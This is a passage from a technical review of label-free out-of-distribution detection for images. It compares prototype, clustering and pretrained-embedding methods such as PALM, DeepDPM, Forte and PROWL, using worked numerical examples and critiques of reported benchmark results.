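| CIFAR-10 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 72.3 |

PALM has the highest mean, 81.8%, but mainly because it scores well on the ImageNet images with the resizing fault that Tack and colleagues identified. On the other three datasets, PALM averages 77.3% and kNN+ 77.1%. On CIFAR-10, the standard near-OOD test, PALM does worse than the simple MSP baseline and wrongly accepts 87% of the images as in-distribution. In their paper on the birth and death of prototypes, Peng and colleagues got an even lower AUROC for PALM on the same test, 70.2%.

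The same pattern appears on OpenOOD, a benchmark that standardises the choice of datasets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, labelled PALM scored 93.0% on far OOD data, compared with 77.8% for MSP. On near OOD data, PALM scored 76.9% and MSP 80.3%. PALM's tight groups appear to help a great deal with images of a different kind, but not with new classes that resemble the training classes. The label-free version would probably have at least as much trouble with such classes, but nobody has measured this. SSD scored 69.6% with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, using a larger network, which gives a rough idea of what to expect.

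It is also unknown whether the label-free prototypes correspond to CIFAR-100's classes. Lu and colleagues didn't compare them, although the labels were available and they could have used the same accuracy measure as for SCAN. PALM's good results on far OOD data don't show that the prototypes match the classes, because a detector can recognise house numbers as OOD without separating maples from oaks.

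An analysis of the labelled version suggests that at least some classes would share prototypes without labels. Peng and colleagues found that 55 of the 600 prototypes were nearly identical to one from another class, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Most of these overlaps were between similar classes, such as leopards and tigers, roses and tulips, or buses and trains, even though the training used labels and included a loss to keep classes apart. Without labels, PALM is even less likely to separate such classes.

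Shared prototypes may do little harm on far OOD data. Peng and colleagues removed all the collisions by giving each class its own number of prototypes. The mean AUROC rose only from 92.47% to 92.60%, although FPR95 fell by 3.3 points. Collisions should matter more for an unfamiliar big cat, such as a jaguar, which the network might recognise only by details that distinguish leopards from tigers.

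### Later results on CIFAR-100

Research on prototypes since PALM has mostly used labelled training data. Both 2026 papers by Peng and colleagues use PALM's network and five OOD datasets but train on labelled CIFAR-100. The full APEX method, from the paper on adaptive prototypes, reached a mean AUROC of 92.91%, slightly below the 93.82% that Lu and colleagues reported for PALM but above the 92.47% from the repeated run. No later label-free result with the same network and datasets has been found, so 88.07% is still the best known result in that setting.

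Label-free results vary widely with other test data. In Yang and colleagues' adjacent OOD test on CIFAR-100, SimCLR embeddings gave an AUROC of 68.8% with the kNN score and 70.2% with the SSD score, while a classifier trained with labels reached 78.3% with MSP. Even the better of the two label-free scores had an FPR95 of 88.2%.

At the other extreme, Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of 99.9% for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, without labels, in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*. SSD scored far lower, although it also used SimCLR training and a ResNet-50. Their method compresses the embeddings and connects each image to its seven nearest neighbours. It then divides the resulting network into clusters with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with many internal connections and few external ones. This produced 109 clusters for CIFAR-100. An image's outlier score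 is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster.

The clusters can't explain such a jump. When Salhab and colleagues replaced the Louvain algorithm with k-means, the AUROC stayed at 99.9%, and changing the number of neighbours made almost no difference. Sehwag and colleagues had found that using more than one k-means cluster made SSD worse.

Other explanations are possible because of how the experiment was set up. The paper describes training the network on CIFAR-10 and then using it to compute embeddings for all the other datasets. In the test with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the network would therefore already have been trained on the OOD dataset. The paper also doesn't say whether the ID images in the test were new or were the training images used to form the clusters.

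Reusing the training images could alone produce a near-perfect result. With 109 clusters, an average cluster has about 459 images. If the compressed embeddings had 200 dimensions and each cluster were Gaussian, the images used to estimate a cluster's mean and covariance would have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of about 200 from its centre. New images from the same distribution would average about 357, because the estimated covariance fits the training images too closely. A test that compared those training images with new OOD images would then separate them almost perfectly, even if the OOD images came from the same distribution. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether this happened. Until someone repeats the experiment with held-out CIFAR-100 images and a network that has never seen CIFAR-10, the 99.9% is not good evidence that label-free detectors can reliably tell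 the two datasets apart.

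## When the number and sizes of the classes are unknown

SCAN and PALM both require the user to choose the number of clusters or prototypes, and both favour clusters of equal size. Someone with a truly unlabelled dataset knows neither the number of classes nor their sizes.

### Detection with the wrong number of clusters

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet-30 with different numbers of clusters, using CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, as OOD data. The AUROC was 99.1% with 10 clusters, 98.3% with 20 and 98.9% with 30, the true number of classes. Without fine-tuning on clusters it was 93.8%. They conclude that the method can often work without the exact number of classes, although they advise using that number when it is available.

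One easy pair of datasets is weak support for that conclusion. ImageNet-30 contains no birds, and the pretrained network already separated the two datasets well. The three results differ by at most 0.8 points, while repeated runs on two other pairs had standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5 points, so the differences could be chance. A 0.8-point drop would matter more on other OOD data, such as food photographs, where fine-tuning improved the AUROC by only 0.7 points. The test also never used more clusters than classes.

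Lu and colleagues varied the number of prototypes per class only in the labelled version of PALM. Detection was worst with one prototype per class and improved as the number rose. This is weak evidence about the label-free version, where too few prototypes can merge two classes. Labels prevent this by giving each class its own prototypes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that setting the number by hand is a limitation and may affect the label-free version. They suggest future work on a Bayesian method that infers the number.

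The best number of clusters for detection may differ from the number of classes, so an algorithm that counts the classes correctly won't necessarily give the best detector. SSD worked best with one cluster, and Jin and colleagues' detector for text used 30 clusters for six topics.

### A penalty on description length

Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit to the training data, so the fit alone can't determine how many to use. The minimum description length principle chooses the model that allows the shortest description of the data, counting both the model's parameters and whatever the model leaves unexplained. For a mixture of Gaussians, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to apply it:

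$$K^* = \arg\min_k \Big( N(k,D)\,\ln n \;-\; 2 \ln \hat L(k) \Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\hat L(k)$ is the highest likelihood that $k$ Gaussians can give the data, and $N(k,D)$ is the number of parameters they need in $D$ dimensions.

With 100 points from the earlier one-dimensional example, half around −3 and half around +3, a single Gaussian has a BIC of about 523. It has two parameters, a mean and a variance. Two Gaussians have five, because each has a mean and a variance and the model also needs their relative sizes. The penalty rises from 9 to 23, but the likelihood term falls from 514 to about 422, so the BIC falls to about 445. A third Gaussian would add another 14 to the penalty and could only fit chance patterns, so the BIC will usually be lowest with two.

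APEX, a 2026 method based on adaptive prototype manifolds, sets the number of prototypes separately for each class. Before training, Peng and colleagues compute DINOv2 embeddings of the training images, fit mixtures with different numbers of components to each class, and keep the number that gives the lowest BIC. Training then proceeds much as in PALM, but with these numbers instead of six prototypes for every class.

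APEX needs class labels to fit the mixtures and to train the network, and its published experiments include no test on unlabelled data. The formula itself doesn't require labels, so a label-free version could fit one mixture to the whole training set. It would have to find perhaps hundreds of groups at once, instead of a few within each known class.

Even with labels, it is unclear how much choosing the number of prototypes for each class helps. On CIFAR-100, the BIC numbers cut PALM's average FPR95 by 3.3 points to 30.1%. When Peng and colleagues shuffled these numbers among the classes, FPR95 was 30.8%, so most of the improvement remained. The 0.7-point difference is also smaller than the 1.3-point variation they report for the BIC version, though they take it as proof that each class needs its own correct number.

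### Dirichlet-process clustering

A Dirichlet-process mixture, the kind of Bayesian method that Lu and colleagues have in mind, allows for infinitely many clusters, of which a finite dataset uses only some. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, give the rule for a new point $x$:

$$P(\text{cluster } k) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid D_k), \qquad P(\text{new cluster}) \propto \alpha\, p(x).$$

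$N_k$ is the number of points already in cluster $k$, and $p(x \mid D_k)$ is the predictive density at $x$ given those points. $p(x)$ is the predictive density at $x$ for a cluster with no members yet, and $\alpha$ controls how readily new clusters form.

Ronen, Finder and Freifeld (2022), in *DeepDPM*, apply this model to image embeddings. A small neural network assigns the images to the current clusters, and a further network for each cluster divides it into two subclusters. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm proposes either splitting clusters into their subclusters or merging neighbouring clusters. It accepts a split with probability $\min(1, H)$, where

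$$H = \frac{\alpha\,\Gamma(N_1) f(X_1)\,\Gamma(N_2) f(X_2)}{\Gamma(N) f(X)} .$$

The cluster $X$ has $N$ points, and its subclusters $X_1$ and $X_2$ have $N_1$ and $N_2$ points. $\Gamma(N)$ equals $(N-1)!$, and $f$ is the likelihood of a set of points under a single Gaussian, averaged over the Gaussian's possible means and covariances.

For the 100 points around −3 and +3, fitting each group separately raises the log-likelihood by about 115. The gamma functions lower $\ln H$ by 70, so with $\alpha = 1$, $\ln H$ is about 45, less a small penalty for the extra parameters, and the algorithm accepts the split. If the 100 points instead come from one Gaussian with variance 1, splitting them at the middle raises the log-likelihood by only about 51, so $\ln H$ is about −19 and the algorithm almost certainly rejects the split. The formula does not favour clusters of equal size.

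Ronen and colleagues tested DeepDPM on 50 ImageNet classes. Starting from 10 clusters, the full version found an average of 55.3 clusters when the classes were balanced, with 66% clustering accuracy, and 46.3 when they were unequal, with 60% accuracy. On the balanced data, SCAN was slightly more accurate when given the true number of classes or one close to it, but its accuracy fell as the given number got further from the true one. On the unequal classes, SCAN did best with 30 clusters, which Ronen and colleagues attribute to its ignoring many small classes.

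An alternative is to run SCAN with different numbers of clusters and choose the best, but this took more than three days, compared with about 11 hours for DeepDPM on a weaker graphics card. Choosing by silhouette score, a label-free measure of how well separated the clusters are, gave 70 clusters for the balanced data and 40 for the unequal data, both further from 50 than DeepDPM's results.

Finding roughly the right number of clusters doesn't guarantee that the clusters themselves are correct, since accuracy was 66% with 55 clusters. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, DeepDPM found 707 clusters and was only 25% accurate.

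These experiments measure clustering, not OOD detection. Cohen and colleagues mention DeepDPM as a way to infer the number of clusters, but they didn't use it in their detector. A Dirichlet-process mixture can also detect outliers itself, using the probability that an image belongs to a new cluster as the outlier score. Linderman and colleagues do this with labelled classes in place of inferred clusters. They estimate each class's covariance matrix by combining the class's own data with information from the other classes. The same approach might help with small clusters, which have too few images to estimate a reliable matrix alone. Linderman and colleagues also cite a 2024 label-free anomaly detector by Kim and colleagues that combines several Dirichlet-process mixtures.

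### What equal cluster sizes do to a small class

Suppose 90 of 100 training points lie at 0 and the other 10 lie at 10. A method that must form two clusters of 50 can put 50 of the points at 0 in one cluster, but the other cluster must then combine the remaining 40 with all 10 points from the small class. The centres are at 0 and 2, so the small class has no prototype of its own, and its members are eight units from the nearest centre.

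The table gives the outlier scores of three new inputs, computed with plain distance. The input at 5 lies in the gap between the classes and should get the highest score.

| Detector | Large class, $x=0$ | Gap, $x=5$ | Small class, $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of 50, centres at 0 and 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| One cluster, centre at 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 50th nearest training point | 0 | 5 | 10 |
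| Two true clusters, centres at 0 and 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Nearest training point | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The first three detectors rank a perfect member of the small class as more abnormal than the input in the gap. The kNN score doesn't use clusters, but with $k=50$ it fails for any class with fewer than 50 examples. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using $k=1$.

More prototypes can also help. With ten clusters of ten points each, the large class can fill nine and leave one for the small class. If clusters must be equal in size, a class that makes up 1% of the data can have its own prototype only when there are about 100 prototypes in total. The number of prototypes needed therefore depends on the sizes of the classes, and one prototype per class may be too few if those sizes differ.

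SCAN's rule is softer than PALM's because it only penalises unequal clusters. But in the example, its usual penalty makes two equal clusters score 1.84 points better than the true 90–10 division. Training can therefore favour splitting the large class if this separates few neighbouring images.

Removing the explicit rule may not be enough, because the embeddings can have a similar bias. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) shows that SimCLR, SwAV and related methods favour features that divide the data into equal clusters. This can make the features worse when the classes are unequal in size. SSD's SimCLR embeddings may therefore be affected, even though SSD has only one cluster.

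### Unequal classes in practice

These problems do not show up on CIFAR-100 because its classes are all the same size, so an equal-size rule gives the algorithm correct information that it would not have in most applications.

Researchers create a long-tailed version by keeping fewer images from each successive class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. With a ratio of 100, the classes shrink from 500 images to 5, and about 10,900 images remain. One hundred equal clusters would hold about 109 images each, so the largest class would fill more than four clusters and the smallest would make up less than 5% of one.

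Methods that infer the number of clusters can miss small classes too. BIC applies the same penalty for an extra Gaussian whether it describes 500 images or 5. With embeddings of 768 numbers and no correlations between dimensions, each extra Gaussian adds 1,537 parameters. Adding one improves the BIC score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 7,100. That is about 14 per image for the largest class in the long-tailed set, but more than 1,400 per image for the smallest.

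Some clustering methods no longer require clusters of equal size. *SP²OT* (2024) traces this requirement in pseudo-labelling to Yuki Asano and colleagues, and describes later work that replaces it with a penalty for unequal sizes. In *P²OT* (2024), Zhang, Ren and He developed a method that starts with the images it can assign most confidently and allows clusters of different sizes. They report better clustering than earlier methods on several datasets, including a long-tailed CIFAR-100, but they didn't test OOD detection.

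Detectors trained with labels have been tested on long-tailed data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, found that existing detectors commonly became much less accurate on such data. They attribute this to difficulty in telling rare ID classes from OOD inputs, which leads to false alarms on the rare classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (2024) argues that detection also suffers on the common classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still relies on class labels, as well as an additional set of outlier images for training.

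There appears to be no comparable published test of a label-free detector. Cohen and colleagues say only that their method may perform worse when classes differ in size. The labelled results suggest that it would, but they don't show by how much.

Such a test would need to report results for each class. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026) points out that the average clustering error can be small even when a minority cluster is lost. In the example with 90 and 10 points, putting every point in one cluster gives 90% accuracy. AUROC and FPR95 can hide the same failure. If a class makes up 1% of the ID test data, ranking all its images as more abnormal than every OOD input lowers the AUROC by at most one percentage point. The threshold used for FPR95 accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it can reject the whole class.

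## Using pretrained vision models in place of training

SSD, CSI and PALM learn their embeddings from the ID images alone. A detector can instead take embeddings from a large, frozen (unchanged) pretrained model such as DINOv2 or CLIP. It then uses the ID images only to find where normal embeddings lie, which it can describe with a centre, a set of prototypes or a list of neighbours.

### One centre on frozen embeddings

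*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) compares two label-free detectors on frozen models. One uses the Mahalanobis distance from a single centre, as SSD ended up doing. The other, ReSCOPED, is based on how the density of ID embeddings changes around the input.

ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the ID embeddings. From this network it estimates $s(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, which points in the direction in which the density rises fastest, and computes

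$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z s(z)\big)} .$$

For a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, $s(z) = -z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T = \lVert z \rVert^2/d$. With 1,024 directions, about 98% of ID embeddings have a $T$ between 0.9 and 1.1. An embedding exactly at the centre has $T = 0$. The Mahalanobis score rates that embedding as the most normal of all, but ReSCOPED flags any embedding whose $T$ is rare in the ID training data, including this one.

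The table shows AUROC in per cent for three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The first number in each cell is for one centre and the second is for ReSCOPED. ImageNet-200 is a set of 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are its near-OOD tests.

| ID data | OOD data | Small model | Base model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
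| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.7 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 96.8 | 98.3 / 96.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4 / 61.7 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 91.0 |

On the near-OOD pairs, switching to a larger model helped much more than switching detectors. With the large model, the two detectors' scores differ by at most one point on these pairs. The 97.0% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is slightly higher than the 96.7% that Cohen and colleagues reached by fine-tuning a vision transformer on pseudo-labels, but the two results come from different pretrained models.

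With CIFAR-100 as unlabelled ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the large model, compared with 69.6% for SSD, which was trained from scratch. A HyperAI leaderboard lists 95.5% to 98.0% for vision transformers fine-tuned with CIFAR-100's labels, so a frozen model closes most of the gap between SSD and these transformers.

A user can still choose the wrong pretrained model. With base-size models and a single centre, DINOv2 embeddings scored 95.2% at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, compared with 92.3% for DINOv3. When the OOD images were SVHN house numbers, DINOv2 scored only 82.9% and DINOv3 scored 99.0%. SVHN is normally the easier test, and a user without OOD examples would have had no warning that DINOv2 would do worse on it.

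### Forte: typicality from several models

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, combine three frozen models: CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, which learned by matching partly hidden versions of images. Forte compares a set of test images with a reference set of ID images. Call the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in its own set the image's radius. Forte then computes four statistics for each test image:

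- Precision is 1 if the test image lies within the radius of any reference image, and 0 otherwise.
- Density depends on how many reference images have the test image within their radius.
- Recall is the share of reference images that lie within the test image's own radius.
- Coverage is 1 if the nearest reference image lies within the test image's own radius, and 0 otherwise.

Forte learns which values are normal by computing the statistics for ID images that stand in for a test set and fitting a density model to the results. The most accurate version overall uses a Gaussian mixture. The Gaussians describe combinations of statistics rather than groups of similar images, so they aren't prototypes.

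With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, this version had an AUROC of 97.6%. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of ID images when it caught 95% of OOD images, which is the reverse of the usual FPR95. The main results don't include a test with CIFAR-100 as ID data. With all of ImageNet as ID data, Forte had an AUROC of 95.0% on SSB-hard, compared with 72.9% for a vision transformer trained with labels and using a Mahalanobis-type score.

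Recall and coverage depend on the other images in the test set. Suppose the reference embeddings lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and $k=1$, so each has a radius of 1. One test set contains inputs at 1.4, 2.6, 10 and 10.5, and a second contains the same inputs except the one at 10.5. The table gives density and recall as plain counts.

| Input | Nearest other test input | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
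|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4, normal | 2.6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10, outlier with company | 10.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, outlier alone | 2.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The lone outlier has the same recall and coverage as the normal input because the nearest other test input is far away, which makes its radius large. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Forte is a two-sample test, but argue that this is usually harmless because inputs in practice come from a mixture of ID and OOD data. However, a benchmark supplies thousands of OOD images from one source, which gives every outlier close neighbours. With a camera that records one strange object a month, Forte would have to rely on precision and density.

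Forte also detects changes that don't affect an image's class. It achieved an AUROC of 93.6% when separating ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Ganguly and colleagues count this as a success, but under the class-based definition of OOD, the flagged ImageNet-R images are false positives. Some of Forte's accuracy on other datasets may also come from differences in style.

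A test within ImageNet avoids most of that problem. The ID images showed vehicles such as ambulances, jeeps and limousines, and the near-OOD images showed others, such as fire engines and tow trucks. AUROC was 87.0% with DINOv2 alone, 88.8% with CLIP alone and 91.4% with both. (The published lists put minivans in both groups, which would make some errors unavoidable unless it is a misprint.)

### Do prototypes still add anything?

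No published work appears to compare k-means, Gaussian mixtures and kNN on the same frozen embeddings with CIFAR-100 as unlabelled ID data. Salhab and colleagues come closest by swapping k-means for Louvain clusters, but their reported 99.9% is too doubtful to support a conclusion.

The indirect evidence suggests that prototypes add little accuracy on the standard tests. If one centre reaches 97.0% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, a hundred centres can gain at most three points. The 86.5% on SSB-hard leaves more room for improvement. But Barkley and colleagues compared one centre with ReSCOPED, not with kNN or prototypes, and they caution that other detectors might not converge in the same way.

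Class structure should matter most when the unfamiliar classes come from the same dataset as the familiar ones. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), kNN on what appear to be pretrained features had an AUROC of 99.6% on images from other domains but only 65.1% on OOD images from the same domain. Detectors on trained networks scored between 73% and 79% on the same-domain images. kNN on good general-purpose embeddings can evidently miss the relevant differences between classes. Prototypes computed from the same embeddings might miss them too, since averaging embeddings adds no information about which differences matter.

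Prototypes save memory, as CSI's cluster centres did, and also computation. *Anomaly Detection by Clustering DINO Embeddings using a Dirichlet Process Mixture* (Schulthess and Konukoglu) replaces stored DINOv2 embeddings with a mixture model to reduce computation on large medical datasets.

### PROWL: prototypes for objects in a scene

A road scene can contain many familiar things and one unfamiliar one, so a single embedding for the whole image is of little use. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger et al., 2024) introduced PROWL (prototype-based OOD detection without labels), which instead uses patch embeddings from a small frozen DINOv2 model.

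An expert first lists the classes that belong in the scene. For road driving there are 19, taken from Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street photographs. For each class, PROWL takes 5 to 20 objects that annotators have outlined and averages the patch embeddings inside each outline to get one prototype per object.

"Without labels" therefore means that nobody trains a network on labelled road scenes. PROWL still needs a class list and up to 380 outlined objects of known class, so it isn't label-free in the sense that SSD and PALM are. But results were already good with five prototypes per class and levelled off at about 15.

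To score a new image, PROWL finds each location's highest cosine similarity $v$ to any prototype and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. The outlier score of a pixel is

$$w = 1 - \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}},$$

and by default PROWL flags pixels with $w > 0.55$.

If the minimum and maximum come from the image itself, as the formula implies, this rescaling makes a pixel's score depend on the rest of the image. In an ordinary scene with similarities from 0.7 to 0.9, a pixel at 0.75 scores 0.75 and PROWL flags it. If the scene also contains an unfamiliar object with a similarity of 0.2, the same pixel scores only 0.21 and PROWL does not flag it. The least familiar pixel always scores 1, even if nothing in the scene is unusual.

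A second step removes many of these false alarms. CutLER, an object finder trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, outlines the foreground objects, and PROWL flags an object if the first step flagged most of its pixels. The table compares PROWL with and without this step to Maskomaly, which uses a network trained on labelled Cityscapes images. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve for OOD pixels, where higher is better. FPR is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged.

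| Detector | RoadAnomaly AUPR / FPR (%) | FS Static AUPR / FPR (%) | RoadObstacle AUPR / FPR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROWL, pixels only | 46.0 / 26.6 | 61.1 / 20.3 | 11.1 / 47.0 |
| PROWL with CutLER | 75.3 / 1.8 | 70.3 / 8.2 | 73.5 / 5.6 |
| Maskomaly | 70.9 / 11.9 | 69.5 / 14.4 | 1.0 / 92.1 |

PROWL with CutLER beat Maskomaly on all three datasets. On the first two, however, other detectors trained with labels but without OOD examples had a higher AUPR, at 79.8% and 87.3%. On RoadObstacle, PROWL was compared only with Maskomaly, and Sinhamahapatra and colleagues produced Maskomaly's very poor result themselves. The RoadAnomaly figures seem to be based on the ten images with public labels.

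Sinhamahapatra and colleagues measured FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD pixels or, if a detector couldn't reach 95%, at the highest share it could reach. PROWL with CutLER can't flag an object that CutLER fails to outline, so some of its low FPRs may have been measured with fewer than 95% of OOD pixels caught.

In the rail experiment, PROWL's results depended heavily on the class list and the object finder. The list had six classes, including trains, platforms and people, and the group inserted artificial objects into the photographs. With pixel scores alone, the areas PROWL flagged overlapped with the true OOD areas by only 8.0% (the shared area divided by the combined area), partly because it also flagged trees and buildings, which weren't on the list. Adding the object finder CutLER raised the overlap to 83.3%.

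*Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) describes another approach, which clusters image features with k-means and then decides which clusters are OOD.

### DynProto: prototypes of the unfamiliar inputs

PROWL's prototypes represent familiar objects. *DynProto* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes of OOD inputs, which it builds while the detector is in use. But it requires ID class labels, because each ID prototype is the mean embedding of one labelled class. It also needs a predicted class for every test image.

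For each ID class, DynProto stores up to 30 recent test images that the model assigned to that class but that look suspicious. It clusters these images and averages each cluster into an OOD prototype $q_j$. With $p_i$ as the ID prototypes, the score is

$$S(z) = \frac{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,p_i)/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{\cos(z,p_i)/\tau} + 5\sum_j e^{\cos(z,q_j)/\tau}},$$

and a low score means OOD. Suppose there is one prototype of each kind and an image has similarities of 0.6 to the ID prototype and 0.7 to the OOD prototype. At a temperature of 0.1, its score is about 0.07. Before DynProto has any OOD prototypes, every input would score 1, so for the first five batches it selects suspicious images with an ordinary score such as MSP.

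With CIFAR-100 as ID data, DynProto averaged an AUROC of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 14.5% over six OOD datasets with a conventional network trained on labels, and 97.8% and 6.9% with CLIP. These results aren't directly comparable with label-free PALM's 88.1% and 43.4%, since DynProto has access to both the labels and the test data.

Its experiments directly compare prototypes with individual examples, but only for the OOD side. On ImageNet's near-OOD datasets, comparing inputs with the stored images one by one gave an FPR95 of 48.1%, and clustering the images first reduced it to 44.3%. On far-OOD data, clustering made almost no difference (9.8% and 9.5%).

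DynProto depends on OOD inputs arriving regularly. With ImageNet as ID data and textures as OOD data, FPR95 was 5.8% when the two were equally common. With 500 ID images for every OOD image, it rose to 67.0%, worse than the 44.4% of a method that uses a fixed list of OOD names. Wu and colleagues reduced FPR95 to 39.0% by mixing artificial noise images into the test data. A version with cluster centres in place of class means could in principle work without labels, but they didn't test one.

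### Has the model already seen the unfamiliar classes?

The main objection to all these results is that the pretraining data probably included the OOD classes. DINOv2's 142 million pretraining images almost certainly include frogs and trucks, so the model that computes the embeddings was trained on CIFAR-10's classes even though the detector was not. CLIP's training data probably also includes the class names. On the HyperAI leaderboard, CLIP scores 94.7% when given the class names of both the ID and the OOD data, which amounts to specifying in advance what to detect. The same objection applies to zero-shot methods such as CLIPN.

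Ganguly and colleagues concede that pretrained models complicate the definition of OOD, because nobody can clearly specify what such varied training data exclude. In their survey, Lu and colleagues give this changing definition as a reason to treat these models separately. A practical reply is that the detector's task is to recognise inputs outside the classes of a particular application. A deer on the road is OOD for PROWL's 19 classes whether or not DINOv2 has seen deer, and any exposure to deer in pretraining is an advantage that a real system could also use.

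That reply works for ordinary objects, but it may not work for a new kind of vehicle or a rare disease, because the pretrained model may have learned no features that distinguish them. Benchmarks made of familiar objects probably overstate accuracy in such cases. Forte separated two collections of MRI scans almost perfectly, but its developers attribute this to differences in how the scans were made, so the result is little evidence that it can detect unfamiliar diseases.

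It is unknown how much the overlap contributes. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's classification accuracy held up well under natural changes in the test images but not under other kinds of change. A comparison with CLIP's pretraining data suggested that similar images there explained part of this success. One could measure the overlap's effect on OOD detection by pretraining the same model twice, once with the OOD classes and once without them, but none of these studies did that.

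## How much class labels help: the analysis by Du, Sun and Li

In the results so far, how much labels help has varied widely. SSD detected house numbers as well without labels as a network trained with them, while labels raised PALM's mean AUROC on CIFAR-100 by about five points. Du and colleagues ask which properties of the data determine how much labels help. They compare a training loss with and without labels and derive a lower bound on the benefit of labels.

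### Images as points in a graph

The analysis treats the ID data as a graph. Its points are the images and their altered copies, such as crops. The edge between two points measures how likely they are to come from the same image. If $T(x \mid \bar x)$ is the probability that altering image $\bar x$ produces copy $x$, the edge weight without labels is

$$w_u(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\,T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x)\,\big],$$

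averaged over the ID images. Copies of different photographs can also have an edge, because a tight crop of grey fur could come from several cats.

Labels add edges within each class $i$:

$$w_l(x,x') = \phi_u\, w_u(x,x') + \phi_l \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\bar x,\,\bar x' \in \text{class } i}\big[\,T(x \mid \bar x)\,T(x' \mid \bar x')\,\big].$$

The numbers $\phi_u$ and $\phi_l$ set how much each kind of edge counts. The added term connects copies of any two images in the same class, even if the images look nothing alike.

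### From edges to embeddings

Let $A$ be the matrix of edge weights, with each entry divided by the square root of the product of the two points' total weights. The analysis gives each point an embedding of $k$ numbers, chosen so that the inner products of the embeddings reproduce $A$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_F \lVert A - F F^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

$F$ has one row per point, and the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The best solution uses the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A$, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. An eigenvector has one entry per point, and eigenvectors with large eigenvalues have similar entries for strongly connected points.

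The matrix is far too large to factorise directly for real images. Expanding the square, however, turns the problem into a contrastive loss that a network can minimise. Without labels and with $\phi_u = 1$, it is

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)^\top h(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(h(x)^\top h(x^-)\big)^2\big],$$

where $h$ is the network's embedding, $x^+$ is another copy of the same image as $x$, and $x^-$ is a copy of a randomly chosen image. As in SimCLR, training pulls partners together and pushes random pairs apart. With labels, images of the same class also count as partners. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would compute the eigenvector embeddings, apart from a rescaling of each point and a possible rotation.

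The graph excludes OOD images because the detector never trains on them. The analysis gives each OOD image the embedding whose inner products with the ID embeddings best match the image's links to the ID points.

### Two familiar cat breeds and an unfamiliar one

Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with cats. Ragdolls and Sphynxes are the ID classes, Scottish Folds are near OOD and dogs are far OOD.

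A small numerical version has one indoor and one outdoor photograph of each of two ID breeds. If the background dominates the crops, each photograph might have an edge weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to the photograph with the same background, 0.1 to the other photograph of its breed and 0.1 to the remaining one. The eigenvector that separates indoor from outdoor photographs has an eigenvalue of 0.6, and the one that separates the breeds has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. A two-dimensional embedding keeps the background eigenvector and a constant one with eigenvalue 1, so it does not separate the breeds.

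Now suppose labels add 0.5 to every edge within a breed, including each photograph's edge to itself, and we then halve all the weights so that each photograph's edges again sum to 1. The breed eigenvalue rises to 0.6 and the background eigenvalue falls to 0.3, so breed replaces background in the embedding.

The table adds an indoor Scottish Fold that resembles both breeds equally, with links of 0.4 to each indoor cat and 0.1 to each outdoor cat. It also adds a dog with links of 0.05 to all four cats.

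| Photograph | Embedding without labels | Embedding with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ragdoll, indoors | (0.50, 0.39) | (0.50, 0.39) |
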